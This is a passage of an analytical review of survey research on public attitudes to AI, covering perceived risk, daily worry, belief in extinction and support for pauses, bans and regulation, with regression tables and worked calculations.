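One could object that the association is nearly true by definition. Someone who says AI will do more good than harm has already judged it favourably, and opposing restrictions may be little more than another way of expressing that judgment.

Palm and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They asked people whether the benefits of developing AI further outweigh the risks, and whether they supported developing it further. They ran the same regression on each answer. The table gives the coefficients in points on a seven-point scale.

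| Predictor | Benefits outweigh risks | Support for development |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI writing tools such as ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Wanting Silicon Valley to be free to innovate | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Trust in science | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Education | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Wanting scientists to understand the problems before release | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Being female | −0.28 | −0.36 |

The two columns are so similar that the questions may largely measure one attitude. In that case, it would be unsurprising for answers to one question to predict answers to the other, although Palm and colleagues didn't estimate how well they do.

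People can support both AI's development and rules for it, though. The statement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications is close to the reasoning behind drug approval. Someone who strongly agreed with it would rate the balance of benefits and risks only about half a point lower than someone who was neutral (3 × 0.16 = 0.48). Many people could therefore agree with the statement and still expect AI to do more good than harm, just as people can value medicines and want the FDA to check them.

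The April 2023 totals show that many people expected more good than harm from AI and also wanted an FDA-style agency to regulate it. Some 48% of adults expected more good than harm, while 30% either opposed the agency or didn't know. Even if all of that 30% expected more good than harm, at least 18% of adults held both views. That is more than a third of those who expected net good, and the real share is almost certainly higher, because some of the agency's opponents will have expected harm.

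The same calculation proves less for the pause. Supporters made up 51% of adults, and the totals allow for the possibility that almost none of them were optimists. But only 25% of adults opposed the pause, so at least 23% of adults, or nearly half of the optimists, expected more good than harm without opposing it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found larger exceptions to the pattern that people who expect more good than harm from AI oppose restricting it. Besides the public, they surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, yet they supported government regulation almost exactly as much and careful management slightly more. Among the public, older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI but were also less keen on regulating it. People with higher incomes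 or analytical jobs saw more benefit for themselves and were more likely to want regulation.

The good-or-harm question also doesn't specify what policy respondents should assume. Some people may expect more good than harm because they think the government will step in, and others may expect harm because they think it won't. Those optimists would support an agency, which weakens the association between optimism and opposing restrictions that the objection treats as automatic. Pollsters could find out how common they are by asking the question twice, once supposing that AI is regulated and once supposing that it isn't.

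## Perceived-risk scores in later and larger studies

Elsey and Moss relied on a single question about whether AI would do more good or harm. Other researchers have measured perceived risk, meaning how harmful a person thinks AI is, and two of their studies seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 US survey, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI in the researchers' model. In a 2025 survey of seven countries, it had almost no correlation with agreeing that AI requires regulation. The surveys differ in several ways, but the most important is probably that the first asked about restrictions and the second about regulation in general.

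### Four statements about harm

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers that 1,099 US adults gave in a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran the supplement online between May and July 2023. The researchers recruited a sample to match census figures for age, gender, race, education, income and region.

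Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations. The average answer was lowest for extinction, at 3.86, and highest for harm to future generations, at 5.07. A person's perceived-risk score is the average of their four answers. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI could still get a fairly high score, because they could also accept that it "may be harmful" to somebody.

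In the survey's original report, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) kept the extinction statement separate from the three statements about harm. They averaged it with a statement about whether humanity could control powerful AI and another about whether AI safety was among the world's most important issues. Bullock and colleagues instead combined extinction with the three harms. Answers to those four statements are closely correlated (reliability 0.88), so it's reasonable to average them, but the combined score can't show how much belief in extinction matters apart from fear of other harms.

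The researchers built two measures of policy support in the same way. The score for slowing AI averages support for public campaigns to slow its development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The score for bans covers bans on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and sentient AI. The survey also repeated YouGov's question about a six-month pause, but neither score includes it, so the score for slowing AI is closely related to support for a pause but does not measure it directly.

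Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans. Bullock and colleagues fitted a regression for each support score, first using demographics and three kinds of trust, then adding perceived risk. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

| Predictor | Slowing, without perceived risk | Slowing, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
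|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

The coefficients for perceived risk are large. Among people with the same background and the same levels of trust, the model predicts that someone who averages 6 on the four statements will score 1.9 points higher on slowing AI and 2.4 points higher on bans than someone who averages 2. Both outcomes use seven-point scales.

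Some of this could come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content. All four risk statements describe harm and all three ban statements propose a ban, so people with this habit would score high on both. The slowing score is less affected because it includes a reversed question, which also gives a rough idea of how common the habit is. The average answer was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it. Consistent answers would add up to 8, and these add up to 8.30, so the average tilt towards agreement is small, about 0.15 points a question. A few people may still have a much stronger tilt.

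Bullock and colleagues checked whether asking everything in one survey had distorted their results. A single factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the main measures, below the 50% that researchers conventionally treat as a warning sign. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out distortion, and that asking so many questions about AI risk may have influenced people's answers.

### Trust in government, companies and AI

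People who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing or banning AI, while people who trusted AI itself were less supportive. Trust in AI companies was also associated with less support for slowing AI, but it had no clear association with support for bans after controlling for perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may reduce support mostly by lowering perceived risk, since people who see less danger see less need for a ban. Seeing danger in AI could also make people trust the companies less.

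The result for government is easy to miss in the simple correlations. Trust in government correlates at only −0.05 with support for slowing AI, yet its coefficient without perceived risk is 0.23. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI (0.39), and both of these go with less support. The three coefficients in the table's first column almost exactly reproduce the simple correlation:

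0.23 + 0.50 × (−0.27) + 0.39 × (−0.37) = −0.05

So people who are more trusting in general are no more supportive of slowing AI than others. But among people who trust companies and AI equally, those who trust the government more are more likely to support a slowdown.

"Trust in government" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because only one of its three questions asks about trust. The other two ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, the coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08 for both policies. Part of the association therefore seems to come from thinking that governments could enforce a slowdown. In *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that similarly found that people with little trust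 in government and parliament preferred voluntary AI rules or none at all.

### One question in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they asked whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society". The seven answers ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", with "neither an opportunity nor a risk" in the middle. On another seven-point scale, respondents said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation".

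Most people agreed, and the average was 5.28. But the correlation between answers about risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. In a linear model, the answers about risk would account for about 1% of the variation in support, compared with 36% if the correlation were 0.60.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a regression that compared three groups within each country, controlling for demographics, ideology, knowledge of AI, and trust in government and technology firms. People who leaned towards "risk" scored 0.634 points higher on support for regulation than people who leaned towards "opportunity". People who answered "neither" scored 0.212 points lower than the "opportunity" group, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to −0.07. This second gap was larger in a model that predicted whether people agreed at least somewhat that AI requires regulation. Compared with the "opportunity" group,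 the odds of agreement were about half as high in the "neither" group and about 70% higher in the "risk" group.

Support for regulation is therefore lowest in the middle of the risk scale. The models that Elsey and Moss used would miss this dip because they assume a monotonic effect, one that only rises or only falls. A correlation would miss only a little of the pattern. If 50% of respondents saw opportunity, 20% were neutral and 30% saw risk, the group differences from the regression would give a correlation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.20 for a measure that allowed for the dip.

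One possible reason for the dip is that people with no opinion, or who want to finish quickly, answer 4, the midpoint, to both questions. That is well below the average for regulation. If people who see opportunity average 5.2 and neutral people would otherwise do the same, about a sixth of the neutral group answering 4 regardless would produce the observed dip. If the neutral group's real opinion lay halfway between those of the other two groups, it would take about a third. That is a large share but not impossible, given that about 39% of respondents failed an attention check, though Lundgren and Tallberg describe the check as demanding.

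The dip may also reflect a real opinion. Someone who thinks AI is neither an opportunity nor a risk may think it's unimportant and so not worth regulating, while someone who expects AI to transform medicine might well want rules for it. The regression can't be used to distinguish this explanation from careless answering. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated their main experiment with attentive respondents only, and the results hardly changed, but they describe no such check for this regression.

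The two studies disagree less than their correlations of 0.60 and 0.11 suggest. In the seven countries, people who saw risk scored about 0.6 points higher than people who saw opportunity. The US model predicts a difference of 1.9 points in support for slowing AI between scores of 2 and 6, the midpoints of the equivalent ranges. The US difference is still about three times as large, and this gap remains unexplained.

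### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg's main study was a conjoint experiment. In this method, respondents choose between invented options that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Here the options were proposals for regulating AI, and each had three features:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
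|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthening people's safety against AI harms | Strengthening technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

These features can combine into eight proposals. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before seeing the pairs for each area, they read a short text on the benefits and risks in that area. They picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

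A computer assigned the features at random, except that it never paired two identical proposals. So the proposals aimed at safety were, on average, like the others in every other respect, and the same kinds of people saw them. If respondents chose the safety proposals more often, it must be because of their purpose.

Respondents chose safety-oriented proposals 56% of the time and innovation-oriented ones 44% of the time, a difference of about 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so those choices could not reflect it. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen safety about 61% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% = 56%). The other two features mattered much less. On average, respondents preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones by about 3 points each.

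Lundgren and Tallberg then compared people who leaned towards seeing AI as a risk with people who leaned towards seeing it as an opportunity. The first group had a substantially stronger preference for safety. The preference was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and among those who expected AI to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted all three results before collecting the data, so the results are less likely to be flukes.

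Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, not people's views of AI, so perceived risk may not cause the stronger preference for safety. They also left out everyone who gave the middle answer about risk, so the comparison can't show whether the neutral group is unusual here too.

### What the number of questions can explain

Averaging several answers cancels some of the noise in each, so a four-question score usually correlates more strongly with other attitudes than a single question would. The reliabilities that Bullock and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of this advantage. The four-question risk score has a reliability of 0.88, which implies that its answers correlate with each other at about 0.65 on average. A single risk answer would typically correlate with the slowing score at about 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the full risk score. The slowing score averages three answers,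 and a single risk answer would correlate with one of those at about 0.43, which is considerably lower than 0.60 but still about four times as large as 0.11.

The content of the questions may matter more than their number. The four US statements concern only harm, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to weigh risk against opportunity, which is closer to asking about expected net benefit. Someone who sees AI as both risky and beneficial, like most adults in Eom and colleagues' survey, could agree with all four statements but would have to choose a side or a neutral answer on a scale from opportunity to risk.

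However, a question about the overall balance can predict policy views, as it did in April 2023. The direction was the same in the seven countries, where people who saw opportunity supported regulation less than people who saw risk.

### One country or seven

A correlation across several countries can be lower than the correlation within each of them. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI but also the most supportive of regulation (an average of 5.59), which lowers the overall correlation.

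This distortion is limited, though. Average support for regulation ranged only from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, and differences between countries account for less than 3% of the variation in individual answers. If countries accounted for 10% of the variation in perceived risk, and support for regulation fell in a perfectly straight line from the most optimistic country to the least, the average correlation within countries would still be low, at about 0.17.

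The correlation might be much higher in the United States than elsewhere, but Lundgren and Tallberg report it only for all the countries together. Their experiment suggests that safety matters more to Americans than to people in some of the other countries. Safety made US respondents 17 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, compared with 3 points in India and 1 in China, where the effect was not statistically significant. But these are average preferences, so they don't show whether the correlation is higher in the United States.

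People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. The standard deviation of support for regulation was 1.00 in China, 1.59 in the United States and 1.97 in India. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how people use rating scales, not what they want. Such habits add variation unrelated to AI. The two and a half years between the surveys could also matter, since the US answers date from the first months after ChatGPT became popular.

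### Free agreement and forced choices

People can agree that AI requires regulation without giving anything up, but respondents in the conjoint experiment often had to give up a proposal for innovation to get one for safety. Having to choose may reveal differences among people who rate both aims highly.

Respondents in the experiment both rated the proposals and chose between them, so the two measures can be compared directly. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised the average rating by only 0.22 points out of 7. If the ratings varied about as much as the answers on whether AI requires regulation, that is 0.13 standard deviations. The effect on choices was about twice as large, at 0.25 standard deviations. On average, respondents rated even the innovation-oriented proposals above the midpoint.

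Forced choices may therefore help explain why answers differed more by perceived risk in the experiment than on the regulation question. They can't explain the gap between the US and seven-country correlations, because Bullock and colleagues also asked people to agree or disagree, with no trade-off, and still found a correlation of 0.60.

### Restrictions and regulation in general

Slowing or banning AI means having less of it, at least for a time. "Regulation" could mean that too, or it could mean safety standards, privacy rules or a clear legal framework that helps companies sell their products. Someone who sees little danger in AI may reasonably want those.

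The other predictors suggest that the two surveys measured quite different opinions. In the seven countries, people with high education scored 0.66 points higher on support for regulation than people with low education, and the difference between high and low income was 0.62. Both differences are as large as the one between people who saw risk and people who saw opportunity. In the US survey, education was not clearly associated with support for slowing or banning AI. Trust in companies was associated with less support for slowing AI in the US, but in the seven countries its coefficient was 0.133, with an interval that included zero.

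Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment found a similar pattern. It compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of a safety purpose on choices was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the first group. So although education and income predict more support for regulation in general, people with both and a professional or managerial job put less emphasis on safety when it competes with innovation.

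General political views may also shape support for regulation. In Spain, Miranda Olivares and colleagues found that preference for free markets or state intervention was the main predictor of support for AI regulation. This doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear association between support and an ideology score that covered similar questions.

Fear of AI seems to affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any, and the best evidence for this comes from Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI, which left little variation to explain. Whether respondents saw developments in AI as a risk, an opportunity or both explained 0.0% of the variation in whether they wanted legal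 requirements.

Views on strictness varied much more. The survey asked whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. An estimated 48% of people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable thought the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But support for legal requirements was almost the same among people who thought the rules were appropriate (92%) as among those who thought they weren't strict enough (93%). It was much lower, at 73%, among those who thought the rules were too strict.

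Together, these estimates show that fear has little effect on support for having some rules. About 91% of the most fearful group would want legal requirements, compared with 88% of the least fearful. This 3-point gap is much smaller than the 31-point gap in wanting stricter rules. The 31-point gap should be treated with some caution because only 23% of respondents had heard of the European rules, so many were judging something they knew little about.

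Perceived harm can also predict support for milder rules when the questions are more specific. In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, Kieslich and Lünich (2024) asked 983 German citizens about systems that identify people in public places, for example by their faces. They asked separately about banning these systems, having independent experts audit them, and listing them in a public database. People who thought the systems discriminated wanted stronger regulation, while those with more trust in AI or in law enforcement were less supportive of a ban. The respondents were volunteers who don't represent the country, but they were judging a particular harm and rules that could address it, which a general statement like "AI requires regulation" doesn't specify.

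## Daily worry about AI

Elsey and Moss asked how much people worry about AI in daily life, because a person can call AI dangerous in a survey and not think about it again for months. In April 2023, 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and about 7% worried a lot or nearly all the time.

Eleven days earlier, 46% of adults surveyed by YouGov had said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Elsey and Moss warned that such a figure may lead readers to imagine "broad, active emotional engagement" with the issue. Their own result suggests that most people were not engaged in this way.

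### What a prompt adds

YouGov described a frightening possibility and asked people how concerned they were about it. Even someone who had never considered it before could sincerely answer "somewhat concerned". The daily worry question is about a habit, so people without that habit will answer "not at all" or "only a little bit", however bad they think the danger is.

Britons were more likely to choose AI as a cause of human extinction from a list than to think of it themselves. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats and let them pick up to three, about 17% chose AI. The gap is more striking because people seem to have picked only about two threats from the list, but wrote down three. Climate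 change, pandemics and asteroids were all named more often without a list than with one. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the danger from AI plausible only once it is mentioned, or that they think of it but are afraid of looking silly.

Poll results on worry also depend on which emotion the question names. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", compared with 23% for "scared" and 14% for "overwhelmed". In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, though 48% also agreed that they were excited about what it could do for them. Agreeing with a statement about anxiety is easier than picking a strong word from a list, and neither answer shows how often people feel this way.

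The daily worry question is also ambiguous because it covers effects on both the respondent's life and society. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans for Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*. It found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. About 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, while 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Much of the worry people report may therefore be for others.

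### Worry rose between 2023 and 2025

Elsey and Moss repeated the question in early June 2023 for *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), with 2,407 respondents. They then included it in Pulse, a recurring survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities. The first wave, which they reported in *Pulse 2024* (2024), had 4,890 respondents, and the second had about 5,600. Some figures below come from subtracting rounded percentages, so they may be off by a percentage point.

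| Survey | Not at all | Only a little bit | A fair amount | A lot or nearly all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 27% | 45% | 21% | 7% |
| June 2023 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 8% |
| July to September 2024 | 19% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| February to April 2025 | 19% | 37% | 29% | 15% |

The share of adults who worried at least a fair amount about AI grew from 28% to 44% in two years, and the share who worried a lot roughly doubled. Most adults still worried little or not at all.

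The researchers summarize such changes in one number, the probability of superiority. For two adults picked at random, one from each of two surveys, it is the chance that the person from the later survey reports more worry, plus half the chance that both give the same answer. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to worry more.

Based on the table's percentages, if people from April 2023 were paired with people from early 2025, the person from 2025 would worry more in 44.8% of pairs, the same amount in 28.9%, and less in 26.3%. Adding half of the ties to the 44.8% gives about 59%, which matches the 0.59 that Rethink Priorities published.

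The calculation behind this result and the 0.57 for June 2023 compares different people and counts half of the ties as increases. Rethink Priorities is therefore wrong to interpret these figures as meaning that 57–59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The percentages would be the same if 16% of adults had become more worried and nobody else had changed.

Almost all of the increase came before the autumn of 2024. Between the two Pulse waves, the probability of superiority was only 0.51 (interval 0.50 to 0.52). Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to test this with a third wave later in 2025.

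Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), which used a different question, reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has hardly changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. Rethink Priorities first asked about daily worry in April 2023, so we can't tell from its figures whether worry jumped similarly before then.

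Concern that AI will end the human race fell for a while, then returned to about its starting level. When YouGov asked again in November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). By spring 2026 it was 45%. Changes of a few points may be noise, since the last two polls had only about 1,100 respondents each.

Between April 2023 and early 2025, concern about extinction fell by 9 points, while daily worry of at least "a fair amount" rose by 16. By then, more people worried at least a fair amount about AI than expressed concern about extinction, whereas two years earlier the reverse was true. The simplest explanation is that people were worrying more about other things, such as jobs or fake videos. The two organisations also use different panels, which could account for part of the gap.

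### Who worries

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that worry differed little between demographic groups. People with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry a little rather than not at all, perhaps because they did the kind of office work that AI seemed likely to affect first. By 2025, Rethink Priorities was finding more worry among women, Democrats and people with lower incomes.

These differences still leave most of the variation unexplained. Travis M. reports a regression in which 12 characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the variation in people's average concern about 16 possible harms. Only being a woman and being spiritual were clearly associated with concern, both modestly. The sample was small and the survey measured prompted concern rather than daily worry, but if daily worry follows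 the same pattern, differences in background can't explain much of its link with support for a pause.

### What worried people believe

Beliefs about AI predict worry better. Elsey and Moss fitted a model of worry in addition to their two policy models. Of the three beliefs in the worry model, expected harm had the strongest association with worry, followed by belief in extinction within 50 years and then by the belief that AI would become more intelligent than people.

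The weakness of the last one isn't very surprising, because superhuman intelligence is not a harm in itself and some people look forward to it. An estimated 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely, and 72% worried little or not at all, so at least 39% must have been in both groups (67 + 72 − 100 = 39).

More surprisingly, the prospect of extinction troubles people less than a general expectation of harm. Elsey and Moss conjectured that losing a job is easy to imagine, while extinction is abstract even to people who believe in it. People may also feel they have some control over everyday harms, and so keep thinking about what they could do. Or the question about whether AI will do good or harm may capture many different concerns.

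Travis M.'s results fit the idea about concreteness better than the one about control. Participants read short descriptions of the 16 harms and rated their concern about each. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, ahead of job losses. These three are easy to picture, and the descriptions included real cases, but an individual can do very little about state surveillance or widespread fake videos. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants were again reacting to a prompt and might not worry about any of these harms in daily life.

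The catch-all explanation is probably the safest of the three, since it needs no theory of what makes people anxious. The worry question and the "harm" side of the good-or-harm question both cover AI's negative effects in general, and extinction is just one of those effects. Worry could also come first and make people gloomier about everything they are asked to predict.

The second Pulse wave suggests that people tend to hold different worries about AI together. About half of the respondents, 2,818 people, rated their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. Average agreement was 1.4 for a statement about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and 1.2 for one about severe danger from AI. A version of the ethics statement that put these problems ahead of more speculative harms averaged 1.0. A statement that developers should accelerate AI to gain its benefits,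 instead of focusing on risks, averaged −0.3.

People who worried more in daily life tended to agree more with all of the statements about risk and less with the one about acceleration. Rethink Priorities shows the sizes of these correlations only in a figure. In the 2024 wave, agreement with the danger statement had a rank correlation of 0.49 with agreement that ethics should come before speculative harms, and −0.34 with support for acceleration. The positive correlation is surprising because the ethics statement seems to play down the danger that the other one describes. Campaigners on AI ethics and on extinction sometimes treat each other as rivals, but most of the public apparently doesn't see a need to choose between the two concerns.

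The danger statement in 2024 also included research, regulation or pauses in development as a response, so anyone who agreed with it was partly endorsing a policy. Calling for acceleration is close to rejecting a pause. The correlations between worry and these statements in the second wave therefore seem to support the link between worry and views on a pause that Elsey and Moss found in 2023, but only weakly, because each statement mixes a policy with a view of the danger. Someone who worries about AI is unlikely to agree with the acceleration statement, whatever they think of a pause, because it includes setting risks aside.

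### Wanting rules without worrying

In the April 2023 models, worry still predicted support for a pause among people who expected the same balance of good and harm, but it didn't clearly predict support for an FDA-style agency, possibly because few people worried very much. If anxiety affects views on regulation only when it's fairly strong, the effect would appear only among the 7% who worried a lot or more, about 170 of the 2,444 people sampled. With support around 70%, the sampling error for a group that size is about 7 percentage points either way.

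The model also has to separate worry from expected harm, which is difficult because few very worried people can be matched with calm people who expect as much harm. But the result for the pause was clear with the same 170 or so very worried people, so their small number can't fully explain the unclear result on the agency question. A survey like the 2025 Pulse wave would include about 840 people who worry a lot, so repeating the agency question there would be much more informative.

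People can want rules for something without being anxious about it. Most people who want the FDA to check medicines probably don't worry about their medicines every day. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 75% of adults wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more, but only 23% described themselves as scared. At least 52% of adults therefore wanted more regulation without describing themselves as scared, which is more than two-thirds of everyone who wanted it.

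This holds even for extinction. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and that 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all. At least 27% of adults, nearly half of those who agreed, must therefore have agreed while worrying little or not at all.

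Anxious people could still support regulation more than calm people do. But if someone can answer "yes" just because they think powerful products need checks, a yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of how they feel.

### Worry about climate change

Climate change is the obvious comparison, because worry about it predicts support for climate policy very well. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (Smith and Leiserowitz, 2013) analyzed a nationally representative survey of 1,001 US adults from the winter of 2009–10. Respondents rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions when thinking about global warming, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). They also rated whether global warming was a good or bad thing, and how much they supported nine policies, from research on renewable energy to a higher gasoline tax. The researchers averaged the nine policy ratings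 into one score.

They first ran separate regressions for each kind of predictor, then combined all the predictors in a full model. Each model included 837 people. The table gives some of the standardised coefficients.

| Predictor of support for climate policies | With predictors of the same kind | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Judging global warming to be bad | 0.53 | 0.10 |
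| Egalitarian values | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Hope | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Interest | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fear | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The ten emotions and two combinations of them explained 50% of the variation in support, while the good-or-bad judgment alone explained 28%. In the full model, worry was the strongest predictor, and the coefficient for the good-or-bad judgment shrank to a fifth of its original size. The model predicts that someone one standard deviation more worried than an otherwise identical person will score about 0.18 points higher on the four-point policy scale (0.25 × 0.70).

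The general judgment of good and harm still predicted support for the FDA-style agency, but the association between worry and support became uncertain. The overlap between the two attitudes can't explain this by itself, because worry about global warming also correlated with judging it to be bad, at 0.65, and still predicted support.

The worry questions were quite different, though. Smith and Leiserowitz asked what people felt when they thought about global warming, so someone who rarely thought about it could still answer "very strongly". This is closer to YouGov's question about concern than to one about worry in daily life. It also divided people more evenly. Half of respondents felt moderately or very worried about global warming, while 28% worried about AI a fair amount or more in April 2023.

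The good-or-bad question probably also predicts policy support less well for climate change than for AI. Few people who accept that the planet is warming think it will do more good than harm, so many of those who don't call it bad may simply doubt that it's happening. But people who accept that AI exists can still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its harms. So for AI, the answers should predict more of what people want done, and knowing how much they worry should add less.

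The climate policies were also easier to predict because the climate score averaged nine answers, while Elsey and Moss asked a single question about the agency. The climate policies also had a long political history. Political ideology had a coefficient of 0.35 in the model that used only background characteristics, so respondents already took political sides on them. However, ideology can't explain worry's coefficient in the full model, because that model controls for ideology.

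Smith and Leiserowitz concluded that campaigners might do better to use "worry appeals" than to frighten people. They argued that worry leads people to look for information and weigh their options, while intense fear makes them turn away. The near-zero coefficient for fear is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Fear correlated at 0.67 with worry, so frightened people were mostly worried too, and the coefficient shows only that fear added almost nothing among people who were equally worried, sad, angry and so on. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether worry came before support. The researchers thought it unlikely that supporting climate policies makes people worry, but someone who joins a campaign may well start to.

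The British study *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 people about ten emotions and nine climate policies. Worry had a coefficient of only 0.03, but this is weak evidence of a failed replication, because the survey asked how people were feeling at that moment about anything at all, and the emotions and gender together explained only 5% of the variation in support. Fear went with more support (0.20) and dread with less (−0.24). These opposite results are hard to interpret because the two feelings are so alike, and with ten emotions in the model, one such result could easily be chance.

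The British study suggests that general worry has little to do with support for climate policies. If that's also true of AI, general anxiety won't lead people to favour a pause. The worry would have to be about AI, as it was in Elsey and Moss's question.

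## Belief that AI could cause human extinction

In April 2023, belief that AI could cause human extinction was associated with support for a pause on AI research. It's hard to say how many people hold that belief, because survey answers vary enormously with the period asked about and the answer format. Most people can say roughly how often they worry about AI, but far fewer have ever estimated the chance that it will wipe out humanity, so many make up a figure when a pollster asks.

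### How many people expect extinction

The table shows five results from two months of 2023.

| Poll | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | No limit | "Very" or "somewhat" likely | 44% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Next 10 years | At least "moderately likely" | 9% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Next 50 years | At least "moderately likely" | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | No limit | AI chosen as the likeliest cause | 4% |
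| Elsey and Moss, June | By 2100 | Median probability | 15% |

Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The time frame clearly affects answers, since the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled when the period grew from 10 to 50 years. The wording may also matter, because "somewhat likely" could sound weaker than "moderately likely".

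The 4% comes from a question about which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war got 42% and pandemics got 8%. The question only ranks the dangers, so someone who gave AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance would choose nuclear war. Slightly more people mention AI when they can name several dangers. Rethink Priorities cites earlier surveys in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI when they wrote down three likely causes.

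Most people who supported a pause in April 2023 did not think AI was moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if all of the 22% of adults who did think so supported a pause, they would make up less than half of the 51% in favour, so belief in extinction can't be the main reason a pause is popular.

Age groups even show the opposite pattern. Older people were less likely to think that AI might cause extinction, yet the oldest were the most supportive of a pause. This is consistent with the association Elsey and Moss found, because their model compares people of similar ages. But it means a group's average belief is a poor guide to its views on a pause.

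### Percentages instead of words

In June 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. The figures differ so much because a minority gave very high answers.

For example, suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 33, 50, 60 and 80. The most common answer is 1. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, at 15, and the mean is 260 / 10 = 26. The two highest answers make up more than half of the total. A headline saying that these people see a 26% chance of extinction would not describe any of them very well.

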